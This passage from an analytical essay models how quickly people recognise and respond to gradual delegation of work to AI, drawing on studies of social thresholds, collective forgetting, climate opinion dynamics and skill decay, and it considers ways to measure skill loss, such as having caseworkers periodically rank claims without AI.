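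Real crowds may be less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to exact thresholds, presumably because somebody will occasionally join early and bridge a gap between thresholds. But thresholds can also rise as delegation proceeds. Granovetter expects teachers without tenure to need more company than tenured teachers before they strike. Caseworkers who have just watched the county leave several posts empty may likewise need more colleagues to go first.

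A delay caused by thresholds can be harmful. *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025) simulates a society in which a committed minority may persuade others to support climate action, and finds that the date at which opinion tips strongly affects later temperatures. Its settings mostly make opinion tip in about half the simulations, so the results can't be used to estimate how likely tipping is.

*Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system* (Moore, Lacasse and colleagues, 2022) presents a much fuller model of climate policy, with shifting baselines, social pressure and slow political institutions. In one set of simulations, people who judged the weather against a fixed baseline all came to support climate policy. When the baseline shifted, an occasional cold year seemed unusually cold, and committed opponents took this as proof they were right. Paying more attention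 to the weather could then increase opposition. A ranking system's performance also varies, so a month with few complaints could reassure people who already trusted it, even as the office delegated more.

Only just over 5 per cent of 100,000 simulations, with settings partly based on past data, followed the two paths on which climate policy came decades late. This is somewhat encouraging, because the simulations allowed for both forgetting and slow institutions. However, the opinion polls used to set the model's constants suggest that people's perception of the weather has only a small effect on their views. People seem to learn about climate change mostly in other ways. Scientists have also measured temperatures for more than a century, and nobody has a comparable record of delegation. Moore (2022) admits in *How to model society's response to climate change* that even for climate, the long-term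 data needed to set the constants properly do not exist.

### If memory or the response lag depends on speed

The small model treats *T* as fixed. But if people's memories shortened in proportion to the speed of change, *vT* would stay the same, and faster delegation would be no easier to notice. *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention* (Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues, 2019) gives some reason to worry about this. Its data, which cover several decades, show that public attention to cultural items now rises more steeply and lasts for a shorter time. But losing interest in a topic isn't the same as forgetting how one's job used to work, so *T* may shorten much less than attention has.

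Memory may also fade at more than one rate. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes earlier research in which a fast decay combined with a slow one fitted data on attention to papers, patents, songs and films. A common explanation is that people forget things they only talk about sooner than things that enter their culture. If people's sense of normal were based half on a 5-year memory and half on a 55-year one, the average would still be 30 years, but at 2 points a year recognition would come after nearly 18 years instead of 12.

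*The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) includes a separate rate at which communities move things from conversation into lasting cultural memory. Teaching new caseworkers how the office used to rank claims would raise that rate, which is one way to lengthen *T*. Written accounts may still drift. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares centuries of written records of extreme weather with evidence preserved in nature. The differences suggest that chroniclers judged droughts and floods against what they remembered of recent years. A yearly count of claims staff read in full would therefore be a better baseline than a manager's yearly description of how carefully staff read claims.

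Slow delegation can turn out worse than fast delegation if people take longer to respond as they lose their skills. People who delegate 0.7 points a year have handed over 64 points by the time they recognise the change, compared with 21 for people who delegate 5 points a year. If the response takes half a year for each of those points, it takes just under 11 years at the faster speed and comes in time. At the slower speed it takes 32 years and comes about 9 years too late.

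Fast change could also lengthen the lag if voters change their minds faster than governments can act. *Entrenched time delays versus accelerating opinion dynamics* (Gros, 2017) models a democracy whose institutions respond to what voters wanted some years earlier. When opinion moves quickly compared with this delay, policy overshoots, voters react against it, and politics keeps swinging back and forth. With an average delay of four years, the swings begin once opinion changes on a timescale of less than about 15 months, or about 7 months if the delay is one year. Near this threshold, the modelled democracy also takes much longer to recover from a shock.

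Gros acknowledges that testing the model would take far more data. The model also doesn't obviously describe AI so far, since American opinion about the pace of AI has changed little in three years. But it shows how a government could respond within *b* years and still fail, by doing what voters no longer want.

### Is there a sharp point of no easy return?

In the small model, people can reverse delegation at 79 points but not at 81. More realistically, reversal would get harder gradually, and people would disagree about how hard was too hard. If they would give up at 60 points, the upper speed limit falls from 5.9 to about 3.8 points a year. If they would keep trying until everything had been delegated, it rises to about 7.9. Some speeds would still allow people to recognise displacement in time, but nobody could say exactly what the upper limit was.

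In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) argue that people lose most of their capability once AI capability passes a sharp threshold. In their model, people learn by practising, and learn more easily if they already have some skill. They forget as they delegate, and they delegate more as AI's advantage over them grows. In simulations, people keep more than 80 per cent of their capability while AI is less than about 80 per cent as capable as a human expert. When AI reaches 90 per cent, they keep only 16 per cent. Removing the AI then does little to restore their capability, because they have too little skill left to build on.

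The evidence for this threshold is thin. Park and colleagues estimated rates of forgetting in education, medicine, navigation and aviation from one observed decline in each, and they concede that such estimates don't test the model. They also fitted the model to falling mathematics scores in international school tests, using the spread of the internet as a stand-in for delegation. But scores can fall for many other reasons, and for the average of richer countries they had only seven data points to distinguish a sudden collapse from a gradual one. In their simulations, however, requiring people to do 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserved much of their capability, which would make the point of no easy return harder to reach at any speed.

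*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests that what matters is whether people can still change how AI operates. If so, the share of work that AI does may be a poor guide to where the point of no easy return lies. A county that delegates 40 per cent of its rankings to AI and abolishes its appeals panel might be closer to that point than one that delegates 90 per cent but keeps a working panel that can order changes.

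### Could early sectors warn the rest?

The model treats society as a single unit, but programmers are delegating much faster than most other people. This unevenness may be the best reason to think that speed could help, because people in slower sectors could learn from a fast one before they feel the change themselves.

If one sector delegates 16 points a year, its workers recognise the change after 1.3 years, too late to save their own position. Suppose everyone else takes this as a warning and starts to respond then. A sector delegating 0.5 points a year, which would never have recognised its own displacement, now completes its response after about 11 years and has 160 years to do so. With the warning, there is no longer a minimum speed of delegation below which people fail to respond in time.

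The warning does much less for sectors that are themselves fast. At 7 points a year, workers without the warning would finish their response after 13 years, over a year too late, and the warning lets them finish just in time. Only a warning that comes before delegation begins can help a sector moving faster than *D*/*b*, or 8 points a year. If a benefits office started to prepare five years before it delegated anything, it could respond just in time even at 16 points a year.

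An early case can warn people only if they see it as a loss. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) models workers who start less skilled than the AI. Delegating improves their results at first, but their skills can decline until they do worse than if they had never delegated. Until then, the early sector looks like a success, and other employers have good reason to copy it. Programmers are now writing far more code, so a county director who looks to software companies today may well conclude that she should delegate faster.

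The warning could also stop at the first gap, as the riot does in Granovetter's example. If nurses would act after one other occupation had, and caseworkers after two, programmers could set off both by acting first. If nurses also waited for two, neither group would follow the programmers. Caseworkers may not compare themselves with programmers, who are better paid and can usually find other work more easily.

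How soon an early sector can give a warning depends partly on how quickly its people lose their skills. Park and colleagues put the rate of forgetting at 2 per cent a week for doctors performing colonoscopies and 0.2 per cent a month for airline pilots, which makes the doctors' rate about forty times higher. These estimates are rough, but if the difference is even partly real, trouble could show up in medicine years before it did in aviation, and airlines could act on it while their pilots could still fly well by hand.

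They would need figures to act on. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* suggests measuring the share of tasks that people delegate and occasionally giving them a randomly chosen task to do without AI. A benefits office could have each caseworker rank a few randomly chosen claims a month unaided. If the first offices to delegate published their results, later ones could see how quickly skills were declining before delegating any of their own decisions.
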